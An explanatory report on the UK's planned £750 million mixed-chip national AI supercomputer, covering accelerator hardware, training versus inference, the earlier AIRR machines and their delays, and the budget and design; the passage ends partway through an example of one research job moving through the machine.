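# The United Kingdom's £750 million national AI supercomputer, planned for 2030

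## What is planned, and the terms needed to judge it

The United Kingdom plans to build a £750 million national AI supercomputer and have it fully running in 2030. Researchers, start-ups and public services will use it, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government press release that announced the project on 8 June 2026. It will be a mixed-chip (or "heterogeneous") system, which combines several kinds of processor, each suited to different tasks. It will join the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's group of publicly funded AI computers, which approved researchers, small firms and public bodies use free of charge. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for organisations willing to house the machine, schedules phase 1 for early 2028, with up to 10 megawatts of power, and phase 2 for the financial year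 2029/30, with 20 to 30 megawatts in total.

The AI supercomputer can be confused with the Edinburgh national supercomputer, which is also costed at £750 million but is a separate project with its own budget. The Edinburgh machine is for high-precision modelling and simulation, such as climate models and the design of new materials.

### The parts of an AI supercomputer

An ordinary processor can run almost any program, while an accelerator is less flexible but does the arithmetic of AI models much faster. The most common kind of accelerator is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which performs thousands of calculations at once. An AI supercomputer is a large number of accelerators in one place, plus everything needed to keep them in constant use.

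Isambard-AI, the AIRR machine at the University of Bristol, is a useful example because its builders published its specification. The paper *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) lists 5,448 Grace-Hopper chips from the American company NVIDIA, each of which pairs an ordinary processor with a GPU. Every GPU has its own fast memory for the data it is working on, and a specialised network joins the chips. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the storage as nearly 25 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which feeds data to the chips and keeps saved copies of half-finished models. Each GPU needs more than 500 watts of power and cooling, and the Bristol team had to fit more than 5,000 of them into about 550 square metres of car park. Most of the equipment is cooled by liquid rather than air.

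Without the network, the machine could not do its largest jobs. One reason is that the largest models do not fit in a single chip's memory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the internal values that determine what a model does. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that these fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A chip that Google announced in 2026 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so GPT-3 stored this way does not fit on it. A model of 1.8 trillion parameters, the size that public estimates give for GPT-4, would need thirteen such chips just to hold its parameters if they were stored the same way.

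The other reason is time. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data, and Patel and Singh estimate that training LLaMA-3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At its advertised peak of roughly 3.9 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, one Isambard-AI chip would need 52 years to do this, while all 5,448 together would need three and a half days. No real training run gets near the peak, so both times are too short, but the ratio between them is about right. In eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who led the Bristol project, gave a more practical estimate of two or three weeks to train a model with a trillion parameters.

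Splitting the work in this way depends on constant communication. Usually, groups of chips process different pieces of the training data, work out how the parameters should change, and combine their results before starting on the next pieces, repeating this many thousands of times. Without the network, each of the 5,448 chips would again need 52 years to do the work alone. But when the chips are linked, one failed chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, describes a system of 9,600 linked chips with two petabytes of shared memory and a target of spending more than 97% of its time on useful work.

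Plenty of research does not need a supercomputer. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expect demand on Isambard-AI to range from a single GPU to thousands. A doctoral student who needs four GPUs for a week can use four GPUs anywhere.

### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and it requires computation each time. It has two steps, which place different demands on a chip. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Prefill resembles training because the chip does a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. During decode, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, and according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) it performs only about two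 operations on each byte it reads.

For example, when one Isambard-AI chip runs a model of 8 billion parameters for a single user, with each parameter stored in one byte, its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. The chip's GPU belongs to NVIDIA's H100 generation, which has five stacks of memory that can each deliver up to 819 gigabytes a second, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Reading the model's 8 gigabytes at their combined rate takes about two thousandths of a second, while the 16 billion operations that go with them take about four millionths.

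Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. The benefit is limited because the chip also keeps a working record of every conversation and must reread it. Patel and Singh calculate that LLaMA-3 70B's record for one user takes 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000.

Training and inference therefore suit different designs. Training favours raw arithmetic and a network that can move large volumes of data. Inference favours large, fast memory and a network that passes small messages with little delay, since a person or another program is waiting for the reply. Chip makers have mostly improved the arithmetic. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose 17-fold.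 They also wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's own accelerators, solely for language-model inference. Three months later, Quartz (2026) reported, Google announced separate chips for training and inference for the first time. Vahdat writes that both chips can run either kind of work, and the gain from separating them is in efficiency.

AI agents are one reason for the hurry. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, which include planning, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, and choosing the next step based on the results. Each step requires another round of inference. To take invented but plausible numbers, if a chatbot answers a question in 500 tokens and an agent takes 50 steps of 1,000 tokens to complete a task, the agent generates a hundred times as much text for one request. Later steps also require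 more computation than early ones because the agent's working record grows.

### Why mix chips

A mixed-chip system is meant to run each job on the hardware that suits it. Every AI supercomputer is already mixed in one sense, since ordinary processors manage the GPUs, but the British plan would combine several kinds of accelerator in one machine. For instance, prefill might run on GPUs and decode on chips with faster memory. Ma and Patterson report that operators already often put the two steps on different servers. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) justifies the new supercomputer by the shift from general-purpose GPUs towards specialised chips, above all for inference.

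Patel and Singh's review of the field supports part of that case. They find that no single design is best at everything, and they expect systems to become more mixed. But they also find that specialised chips do best on stable, high-volume work, and they call GPUs the flexible default. A research machine's workload is nearly the opposite of stable and high-volume, because its users bring hundreds of different projects and change their methods from month to month. That is a good argument for keeping a large block of general-purpose accelerators, as DSIT intends to do. It also makes the software that sends each task to the right chip about as important as the chips.

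New chip designs can become outdated quickly, too. The American firms Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept everything in very fast memory on the chip itself. Ma and Patterson write that language models outgrew that memory, and that both firms had to add slower memory outside the chip.

### Three ways to measure size

The first measure is operations per second. One exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. These calculations can differ greatly in precision. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Simulations of the climate or of a new alloy usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models work well with shorter numbers, which a chip can process far faster.

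Isambard-AI therefore has two speeds. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give over 21 exaflops at 8 bits, the kind of figure that press releases call "AI exaflops". The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses a test at 64 bits, and there the same machine reached 216.5 petaflops, as TOP500's *University of Bristol* records. That is about a hundredth of the other number. (Some of the difference arises because 21 exaflops is a theoretical peak and 216.5 petaflops a measured result.)

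Comparisons that mix 64-bit and lower-precision speeds are badly misleading. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 ranking with 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It is ten times as fast as Isambard-AI on the same 64-bit test, even though its score is about a tenth of the "21 exaflops" quoted for Isambard-AI at lower precision. There is also no fixed ratio for converting between the two scales. LineShine has no accelerators, and TOP500 (2026) lists it at only 7.92 exaflops on a test that allows lower precision, 3.6 times its 64-bit score.

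Counting accelerators avoids the question of precision, but chips differ in speed. Google's 9,600-chip system has a stated speed of 121 exaflops, or 12.6 petaflops per chip, compared with 3.9 petaflops for each chip in Bristol. By those figures, 1,000 of Google's newer chips equal more than 3,000 of Bristol's older ones. Part of that gap may come from the makers quoting speeds in different number formats. A count is most useful for comparing machines of the same generation, and least useful for a mixed-chip system, where a GPU and a specialised inference chip would each count as one.

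The third measure is electrical power, in megawatts (millions of watts). Isambard-AI runs its 5,448 chips on less than 5 megawatts, or roughly 1,090 chips per megawatt, including the power for cooling, storage and the network. At that density, 20 to 30 megawatts would supply between 22,000 and 33,000 chips of the same type. The new supercomputer will not contain that many chips of the Bristol generation, and each new generation does more computing per megawatt. McIntosh-Smith told eeNews Europe that six times the power at the Bristol site would give ten times the performance with NVIDIA's next chips, or about 1.7 times as much per megawatt. Efficiency also varies among machines on the same Top500 list. On the 64-bit test, LineShine achieves 52 petaflops per megawatt and Germany's JUPITER achieves 63.

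Even so, megawatts are the best available measure of a machine that does not exist yet. DSIT could state a power requirement in July 2026, months before the government signed its first chip contracts for the system. Power is also "a binding constraint" in today's data centres, according to Vahdat. A site with 10 megawatts cannot run a 30-megawatt machine, whatever its owner's budget.

### Renting a machine and being given time on one

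Companies own most of the world's large AI computers. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The five largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited by Patel and Singh. Few of the resulting machines appear in the Top500, because companies have little reason to enter it. Microsoft's Eagle is an exception. It ranked seventh in June 2026 with 561 petaflops, more than two and a half times Isambard-AI's score.

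A researcher can rent accelerators from a hyperscaler by the hour without making a scientific case, and can run whatever the contract allows for as long as the money lasts. At busy times, though, the provider may have no large block of linked chips free, or may want a long commitment before reserving one. AIRR is free to use, but users have to apply, and successful applicants receive a fixed amount of time. Under DSIT's call for a host (the organisation that will house and run the new supercomputer), the government keeps control of access policy, so ministers can favour a field of science or a class of company that could not outbid a bank. Public ownership also provides some sovereign compute, meaning capacity that a country can keep using whatever foreign governments or companies decide, though this protection is partial while most of the chips come from abroad.

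A public supercomputer and a commercial cloud service can feel much alike in daily use. The Bristol team designed Isambard-AI's software for people who had learned to work on cloud services. The two differ in who pays, who decides, and how much capacity exists in a given year, which is where the timetable matters.

Waiting until 2030 has both benefits and drawbacks for British research. Chips improve quickly enough that £750 million should buy considerably more computing in 2029 than in 2026, and the existing AIRR machines will keep running in the meantime. But until the new supercomputer opens, there will be experiments that nobody in Britain can run, grant money will go on cloud rental instead, and researchers will move to wherever the computers are.

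## 2022 to spring 2026: Britain's earlier public AI computers and how long they took

The AIRR machines that British researchers will rely on until 2030 began with a review. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced it at London Tech Week in 2022 and chose Zoubin Ghahramani to lead it, according to ITPro's *UK gov to launch ten-year compute review*. Ghahramani was a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. In March 2023, his panel reported in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* that Britain had 1.3% of the world's computing capacity and none of its 25 fastest machines. The panel also found that AI researchers had the least suitable equipment of all, and Ghahramani wrote in his covering letter that public investment in computing for AI was "seriously lagging".

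The panel wanted an AI Research Resource in place by that summer, with 3,000 top-specification accelerators, according to Tech Monitor. That left only a few months to choose a site, buy the chips and install them. The panel also wanted an exascale supercomputer, meaning one capable of at least an exaflop, by 2026.

The March 2023 budget promised £900 million for both projects, including £100 million for AIRR. In November, on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting the government had called on the risks of AI, science secretary Michelle Donelan raised AIRR's share to £300 million. The money would pay for Isambard-AI at Bristol and a smaller machine, Dawn, at Cambridge, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the public body that distributes most government research funding, expected the two machines to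 increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold, with Dawn fully running by the end of 2023 and Isambard-AI in the summer of 2024.

### Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol's machine has 5,448 NVIDIA chips in 1,362 servers, called nodes. The four chips in each node share about 864 gigabytes of memory, and the whole machine has about 1.2 petabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU, but a single node could hold them twice over.

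The whole Isambard-AI machine runs on less than 5 megawatts. Its measured 216.5 petaflops made it the 11th fastest supercomputer in the world in November 2025, and the university ranks it fourth for energy efficiency. Part of that efficiency comes from its cooling system, which pumps a mixture of coolant and water through small pipes inside the computing hardware. Cooling adds only about 6% to the electricity the computer itself uses. The university puts the extra at 90% to 100% for traditional air-cooled supercomputers. On those figures, the same chips in an air-cooled hall could need around 9 megawatts.

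According to DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025), the government will have invested a combined total of about £350 million in the two original AIRR machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, by 2030. Isambard-AI presumably accounts for most of the money, because it has more than five times as many accelerators as Dawn.

The university's timeline starts in late 2023, when the government confirmed the funding. In early 2024 the Bristol team finalised the design and bought and installed a first, smaller system. Construction on the main site took place in mid-2024. By late 2024 the first users were running trial projects on the small system, and the modular data centre had arrived. The team installed the main system in early 2025, and it passed its acceptance tests in mid-2025. Technology secretary Peter Kyle switched it on at a ceremony on 17 July 2025, which the UK government's *Engines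 of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* gives as the date AIRR became fully operational. Regular use began in August.

Bristol's supercomputer took 20 months, from November 2023 to July 2025. The university says supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years from funding to deployment, and calls Bristol's speed unprecedented.

How fast this looks depends on the starting date. The chancellor first put money into an AI Research Resource in March 2023, 28 months before the launch, and the review that prompted him began about three years before the launch. Bristol built Isambard-AI quickly by the standards of public supercomputing, but it opened a year after the opening date UKRI had given in November 2023.

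### What made Bristol fast

The modular data centre probably saved the most time. The American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) designed Isambard-AI's data centre, which looks like four large shipping containers joined together and has no offices or toilets. A manufacturer can assemble units like these while contractors prepare the ground. At Edinburgh, the builders need 82 weeks to extend a conventional data centre for the national supercomputer, according to a contract notice on Stotles, a procurement website. Those 19 months for the building alone are almost as long as Bristol took for its whole project.

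Bristol also used an existing site, an engineering research centre called the National Composites Centre. The main advantage of an established site is its existing electricity supply. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, warned in *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that a new grid connection can take several years. Edinburgh can switch on its machine in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection. Bristol's Isambard-AI needed less than 5 megawatts.

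It also helped that a single supplier, HPE, provided the computer, the network between its chips and the design of the modular data centre. A company responsible for all three has to make them fit together, and the customer does not have to settle arguments between contractors. The small first system helped too, since the team and its users could find problems on it before the main one arrived.

ARCHER2, the national supercomputer at Edinburgh, was due in May 2020 but opened in November 2021 because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected. The National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th in the world if it had opened on time. It entered the list at 22nd and had fallen to 88th by March 2026. Supercomputers often need replacing after about five years, so an 18-month delay uses up much of the time when a machine is most competitive.

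The supercomputer planned for 2030 looks more like ARCHER2 than Isambard-AI in this respect. It will combine chips from several makers, some of them new designs, and need up to six times as much power as Isambard-AI. A modular building could still save time, but the testing will be harder.

### Dawn and Zenith

Cambridge built Dawn with Intel and Dell, using 1,024 Intel GPUs. UKRI promised that it would be fully running by the end of 2023, two months after the announcement. In July 2024, about 400 of the GPUs were available to a limited group of early users and the public service had not opened, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). The public service opened with the rest of AIRR in July 2025, about 18 months late. Dawn was therefore later than Isambard-AI relative to its promised date, although it was less than a fifth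 of the size.

Its successor, Zenith, uses a third make of chip, AMD. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for the new AMD accelerators at Cambridge, due by that spring, in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight accelerators per node, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Two Zenith nodes could hold the parameters of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, which would take five nodes at Bristol.

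The guide also gives an early example of how a change of chip maker affects users. Programs written for NVIDIA's GPUs in PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, generally run on Zenith without changes. But torchrun, a standard tool for starting large PyTorch jobs, works only within a single node because communication between nodes fails, so users who want more than a node's eight chips have to start their jobs another way. This is a minor nuisance on a machine with one kind of accelerator, but a system with several kinds will have more such problems, and its operators will have to solve them before researchers can move work freely between chips.

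Cambridge held a launch event for Zenith on 10 June 2026, according to Munson (2026), in *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer*. The first outside users gained early access in August, seven months after the January announcement, a far shorter interval than Bristol's. But in the University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, the computing team describes the launch as the result of 18 months of intense work, which puts the start around the end of 2024, more than a year before the public announcement.

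The claim that the upgrade is "six times more powerful" has at least two meanings. The government promised to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold. If Dawn counts towards the new total, Zenith only has to be five times as powerful as Dawn. At the launch, the companies involved said Zenith alone had six times the performance of Dawn, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*.

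Neither version specified a number of operations per second or a level of precision. The machine's size was also unclear at its opening, and a trade report that BeBeez (2026) republished the day after the launch noted that its precise specifications had not been released. "Six times" is plausible as a rough description, but it is too vague to show how much Zenith adds to AIRR.

### Edinburgh: promised, cancelled and restored

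The exascale project was already several years old when the 2023 review endorsed it. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre (EPCC), traces the first draft of a business case to August 2019 in his slides *National Supercomputing* (2025). Ministers did not approve that case, but they funded the project in March 2023 and confirmed Edinburgh as the site that October. The 2024 design had 24,000 GPUs and would have been about 50 times as fast as ARCHER2.

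In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the £800 million plan. The official reason, according to the National Audit Office, was "short-term affordability challenges". A week later, in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024), the computational scientist Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum attacked the decision and the planning that had led to it. They argued that the plan had been underfunded from the start and that it had never been clear where all the money would come from. They wrote that other countries had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale machines while Britain started and stopped.

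The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. If the previous government had announced a machine without securing all the money, its successor would have struggled to pay for it. Cancelling saved money in the short term, but ARCHER2 was ageing and would still need replacing.

Coveney and EPCC both have an interest in more spending. Coveney uses supercomputers for his own research, and EPCC, which has complained of "repeated delays" whenever a national machine needed replacing, runs them. The National Audit Office, which has no such interest, reached much the same conclusion in *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*, judging progress on the national supercomputer "too slow". Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 had both recommended a published plan for replacing old systems, and DSIT and UKRI produced one in July 2025.

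The project came back in June 2025, ten months after its cancellation, with up to £750 million. Edinburgh Innovations' *University to host £750m national supercomputer* (2025) announced it as part of the chancellor's spending review. The £750 million has to cover construction, five years of operation and a contingency reserve. UKRI budgeted £300 million to £330 million including tax for the computer itself, less than half of the total, according to its October 2025 notice on the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2025).

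The dates kept slipping after the funding was restored. In October 2025 UKRI expected to invite bids in February 2026 and start the contract that September. A month later EPCC (2025) hoped to have the machine in place by mid-2027. In its spring 2026 newsletter, which looked back on the first six months of the year, EPCC (2026) still described the start of the procurement as imminent. The procurement began at the end of July.

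On 30 July UKRI had declared the contract exempt from the Procurement Act, the law on public purchasing, on grounds of national security, and dropped the public tender it had planned. EPCC (2026) expects to know the winner in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028.

Construction is further along. The steel frame was complete by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The extended hall will have 24 megawatts of power for the supercomputer, about five times what Isambard-AI uses. But the building contract runs until 17 December 2027, and the National Audit Office gives December 2027 as the date for switching on the machine. The schedule has almost no spare time unless the contractor hands over the computer hall early.

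ARCHER2's service is due to end on 20 November 2026 (ARCHER2, 2026), at least 13 months before its replacement starts, so it will not be available if the replacement is delayed. Parsons called UKRI's decision to close it inexplicable. UKRI believes it can limit the harm by giving displaced users priority on smaller machines. One of these is Cirrus, also at Edinburgh, which EPCC has expanded from 256 to 640 nodes. Cirrus has only CPUs, so it suits programs written for ARCHER2 but cannot substitute for the large GPU system that will follow.

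Chips improved while Edinburgh waited for its machine, but Britain may end up with less than its original target, about two years late. Parsons estimated in 2025 that reaching an exaflop would take 8,000 to 12,000 of the GPUs available by early 2027, instead of the 24,000 in the 2024 design. He also warned that fewer chips would mean less memory. Researchers have used the extra years to adapt their programs to GPUs, which he counts as a benefit. But the auditors expect the machine to reach an exaflop only in the best case, and the 2023 review had wanted that speed by 2026.

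### The twentyfold target

In January 2025, as part of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government promised to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The Edinburgh project was still on hold, and AIRR had not yet fully opened. The government set aside £1 billion for the expansion in its June 2025 spending review.

That July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) specified that AIRR would grow from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of just over £1 billion. Annual spending would rise to more than £300 million in 2029. Including the Edinburgh national supercomputer and other systems, the total for public computing was up to £2 billion.

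To meet the target, AIRR must get nearly six times as much computing for each pound. Its first £300 million bought 21 AI exaflops, at about £14 million each, and the expansion has to add 399 more at about £2.5 million each. Those 399 exaflops would take about 102,000 chips as fast as Bristol's, or about 32,000 of Google's newest training chips, which Google rates at 12.6 petaflops each.

Better chips will provide much of the increase to 420 exaflops by 2030, but some of it could come from a change in counting. The roadmap does not specify a precision for its exaflops, and Isambard-AI's 21 are at 8 bits. Many newer chips can also do 4-bit calculations, often at about twice the 8-bit speed. If officials count 4-bit performance, they could reach 420 exaflops with roughly half the hardware.

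Under the roadmap, DSIT also plans to combine dedicated supercomputers with rented cloud services, look for private partners that might build or operate machines, and reserve part of AIRR for new kinds of chip. Capacity could therefore increase twentyfold without twenty times as much publicly owned equipment.

Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every 14 months, which is fast for a public programme but slow compared with DSIT's forecast in the roadmap that the most advanced AI would need 10,000 times more computing power by the end of the decade. The target would give British researchers far more computing power than they have now but leave them further behind the leading companies.

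DSIT accepted part of the stop-go complaint. It admitted that public research computing faced a "cliff-edge", with most systems due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and it promised funding over several years and regular replacement. According to Narayan's figures, Bristol and Cambridge had the same 6,472 accelerators in April 2026, fifteen months after the promise of a twentyfold increase, as on the day AIRR opened. Zenith was the first addition to AIRR.

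### Promised and actual dates

The table compares a date given publicly early on for each machine with what happened. For the cancelled exascale project, the date is the one the review panel recommended.

| Machine | Early date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, Edinburgh | May 2020 | Opened November 2021 | 18 months |
| Dawn, Cambridge | End of 2023 | About 400 chips in early access by July 2024; full service July 2025 | About 18 months |
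| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Summer 2024 | Launched July 2025 | About a year |
| Exascale machine, Edinburgh | 2026 | Cancelled August 2024 | Never built |
| Zenith, Cambridge | Spring 2026 | Launched June 2026; early access from August | About 3 months |
| Edinburgh national supercomputer | Mid-2027 | Expected in the first quarter of 2028 | At least 6 months so far |

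## June and July 2026: the announcement, the budget and the design

On Monday 8 June 2026, two days before Cambridge launched Zenith, the government announced a much larger addition to AIRR. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, opened London Tech Week that day. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, he promised a strategy for sovereign compute and about £400 million of orders for specialist AI chips. He did not mention a supercomputer, but DSIT announced one the same day in its AI Hardware Plan. Computer Weekly reported in *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* that the £400 million was part of the machine's £750 million budget.

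The UK government wants the new supercomputer to give researchers, start-ups and public services the means to "develop and run AI securely in Britain", and to give British chip designers an early customer. The technology secretary made the industrial case the next day in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*. She said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing, and that the market for AI chips should reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. Her precedent was Inmos, a Bristol chip company that a Labour government backed with £50 million in the 1970s. Some of its former staff later helped to build Arm, now Britain's most valuable company.

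These purposes can conflict, because users want the best chips available, whoever designs them. Ministers said they wanted British designs to form a crucial part of the machine, but Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out that DSIT had not guaranteed British firms any of the chip money. Reuters's *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Sandle, Tabahriti and Young, 2026) reported that the first £150 million of chips would come from British firms, but the government had said only that they were "well placed to compete". The first contracts did go to three British companies, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

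Andy Hazell, who manages user relations at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, called the week a real step forward for British AI. But he wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that Britain's gains would depend on how quickly it could combine policy, computers, chips and talent into one strategy (Hazell, 2026). As a warning, he noted that the American company Anthropic had recently switched off its two most powerful models for every customer, days after launching them. A national supercomputer would not have restored access to those models, but it would let researchers keep running any model whose parameters they held themselves.

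### How the £1.1 billion adds up

The new supercomputer accounts for about two thirds of the AI Hardware Plan's funding. DSIT gives the total as "over £1.1 billion", and the figures it lists add up to £1.118 billion.

| Part of the plan | £ million |
|---|---|
| New supercomputer | 750 |
| Research and development of AI hardware, including at least £20 million for a laboratory that tests new chips | 120 |
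| Hardware security research | 18 |
| Skills: bursaries, doctoral training and support for PhD students | 80 |
| British Business Bank's investment in a new venture fund | Up to 150 |
| **Total** | **Up to 1,118** |

DSIT describes this as public and private investment, as did the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) in December. Kendall called it £1.1 billion of "government support". Her description fits the figures better, since the state owns the British Business Bank and none of the other sums is identifiably private. The private element is the fund that the bank is backing, which Playground Global, an American venture capital firm, will run. The firm can raise money from other investors, but their contributions would be on top of the £1.118 billion. Unlike a grant or a purchase, the bank's £150 million is an investment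 that it hopes to get back with a profit.

The total includes some earlier commitments. DSIT had already announced £100 million of the £150 million for novel chips, and the UK government described only £45 million of the £80 million for skills as new support. Without the earlier commitments, the plan comes to about £983 million.

### Is the £750 million new money?

Neither the June plan nor the July call for a host makes clear whether the £750 million is part of the "over £1 billion" that the government promised AIRR in 2025.

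The evidence suggests that the £750 million is part of the existing budget for expanding AIRR. In July 2026 DSIT wrote that it would "continue the AIRR expansion programme" by investing that sum, and the AI Hardware Plan still gives AIRR's expansion as over £1 billion. If the supercomputer were extra, the total would have risen to more than £1.75 billion, and the government would probably have mentioned the increase at the technology conference.

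The sums are also compatible with this. City AM's *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* reported that DSIT had begun preparing a separate £250 million expansion of AI cloud computing earlier in 2026, as part of the same twentyfold target. The expansion and the supercomputer total £1 billion, or £1.036 billion with the £36 million for Zenith, and the 2025 roadmap promised "over £1 billion". This is weak evidence, because the roadmap's figure has no upper limit and some of Zenith's money came from UKRI.

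The budget also had room for new money. DSIT left some of its programmes out of the research spending tables it published in October 2025, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) counted £3.1 billion that the department had yet to allocate. The £750 million probably comes from the 2025 commitment, but nobody outside government can be sure.

If it does, June's announcement was mainly a decision about how to spend money AIRR already had. Unless the total is well above £1 billion, little would be left for another large AIRR machine before 2030, and the twentyfold target would depend on the new supercomputer and rented cloud services.

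### How the £750 million divides

DSIT has split the budget into £150 million for novel inference chips, £250 million for further specialised hardware, and £350 million for everything else.

The £150 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. The UK government requires the chips to outperform the best existing hardware. The promise lets a company show investors that it has a customer before it has a finished product. Taxpayers do not pay for chips that fail the specification, but the supercomputer would then be missing a part. DSIT expected to award the money in summer 2026, but the first contracts came in December.

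The £250 million is for a later purchase, once it is clearer which designs work. Kendall said it would buy "additional novel inference chips", so that more than half of the machine's budget would go on inference. DSIT uses the looser phrase "additional specialised hardware", which would also allow other kinds of chip.

The remaining £350 million has to pay for hardware from established makers, the data centre and its supporting infrastructure. DSIT has not broken it down further. Spending more on the building and its power supply would leave less for the general-purpose accelerators that most researchers know how to use. If the data centre took £100 million, for example, £250 million would be left for those accelerators, a third of the whole budget.

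The £750 million does not cover running costs. DSIT says only that it may find additional money for them and for a quantum module. The Edinburgh national supercomputer has the same headline budget, but more than half of it is for construction, running costs and contingency, so the AI supercomputer should get much more hardware.

A machine drawing 20 to 30 megawatts all year uses between 175 million and 263 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an illustrative price of 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £35 million to £53 million a year, or up to £263 million over five years, which is more than the budget for the second purchase of specialised chips.

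### The parts of the machine

DSIT published an outline of the design in July and warned that it would adapt the requirements as technology changed. The outline has no chip count, speed or list of suppliers.

The central part, which DSIT calls a "spine", will use hardware from an established maker to provide general-purpose AI computing, probably with GPUs or similar chips. Training will mostly happen here, as will any work that the specialised chips cannot do. A researcher with an unusual program that already runs on Isambard-AI would want to start on the spine.

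Several modules of inference hardware will surround it, each a block of one kind of chip with its own memory and internal connections. DSIT can therefore add new designs over several years. If a chip performs poorly, DSIT would lose the money spent on its module but could still use the rest of the machine. However, each module may need its own software, spare parts and specialists.

The emphasis on inference is a change of policy. In its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT wanted dedicated supercomputers mainly for training and other critical work, and considered rented cloud services particularly useful for inference. Less than a year later, it planned to spend more than half the budget of a dedicated supercomputer on specialised chips, largely for inference. One good reason to reconsider is the rise of AI agents, which use a lot of inference. Another is the wish to support British chip companies, because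 start-ups such as Fractile and OLIX design inference chips and could hardly compete to supply the spine.

All the parts will share storage and a network. The network must connect the modules to one another and to the spine, and carry very large files to and from universities. Each maker's chips may already have fast connections within a module, so the links between modules are likely to be the slowest and most awkward.

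A layer of software will decide where each part of a job runs and move data between chips. DSIT promised in 2025 to build a related system called AIRRPORT, which would let users submit jobs through a single entry point and move them between AIRR's computers. The new supercomputer needs to move work between chips inside one machine, sometimes many times during a single job.

The quantum module is the least certain part of the design. DSIT describes it as an opportunity and has not committed any money to it. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small physical systems to do certain calculations that become extremely slow on ordinary machines, such as working out how electrons behave in a molecule. They are not useful for most AI work.

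### Following one job through the machine

Suppose a chemistry group wants to find a material that absorbs carbon dioxide cheaply. It plans to use an AI agent that can read papers, propose materials, run simulations and learn from the results. The group starts with a freely available model the size of LLaMA-3 70B and copies its own measurements into the machine's storage.

In the first stage, training, the group adapts the model to its field using a few hundred GPUs on the spine. The GPUs read the measurements from storage, adjust the model's parameters and save a copy of the model every few hours. When training finishes, the coordinating software converts the model to a form one of the inference modules can use and loads it there.

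The agent then reads a set of papers totalling about 128,000 tokens. This reading is prefill, so the software runs it on the spine. It produces the agent's working record, which takes up 43 gigabytes for a model of this size. Writing the answer is decode, so the software sends the record to the inference module. A 400-gigabit connection, a common speed in AI data centres, carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes just under a second. The inference module then writes a plan and a program to simulate the first ten materials.

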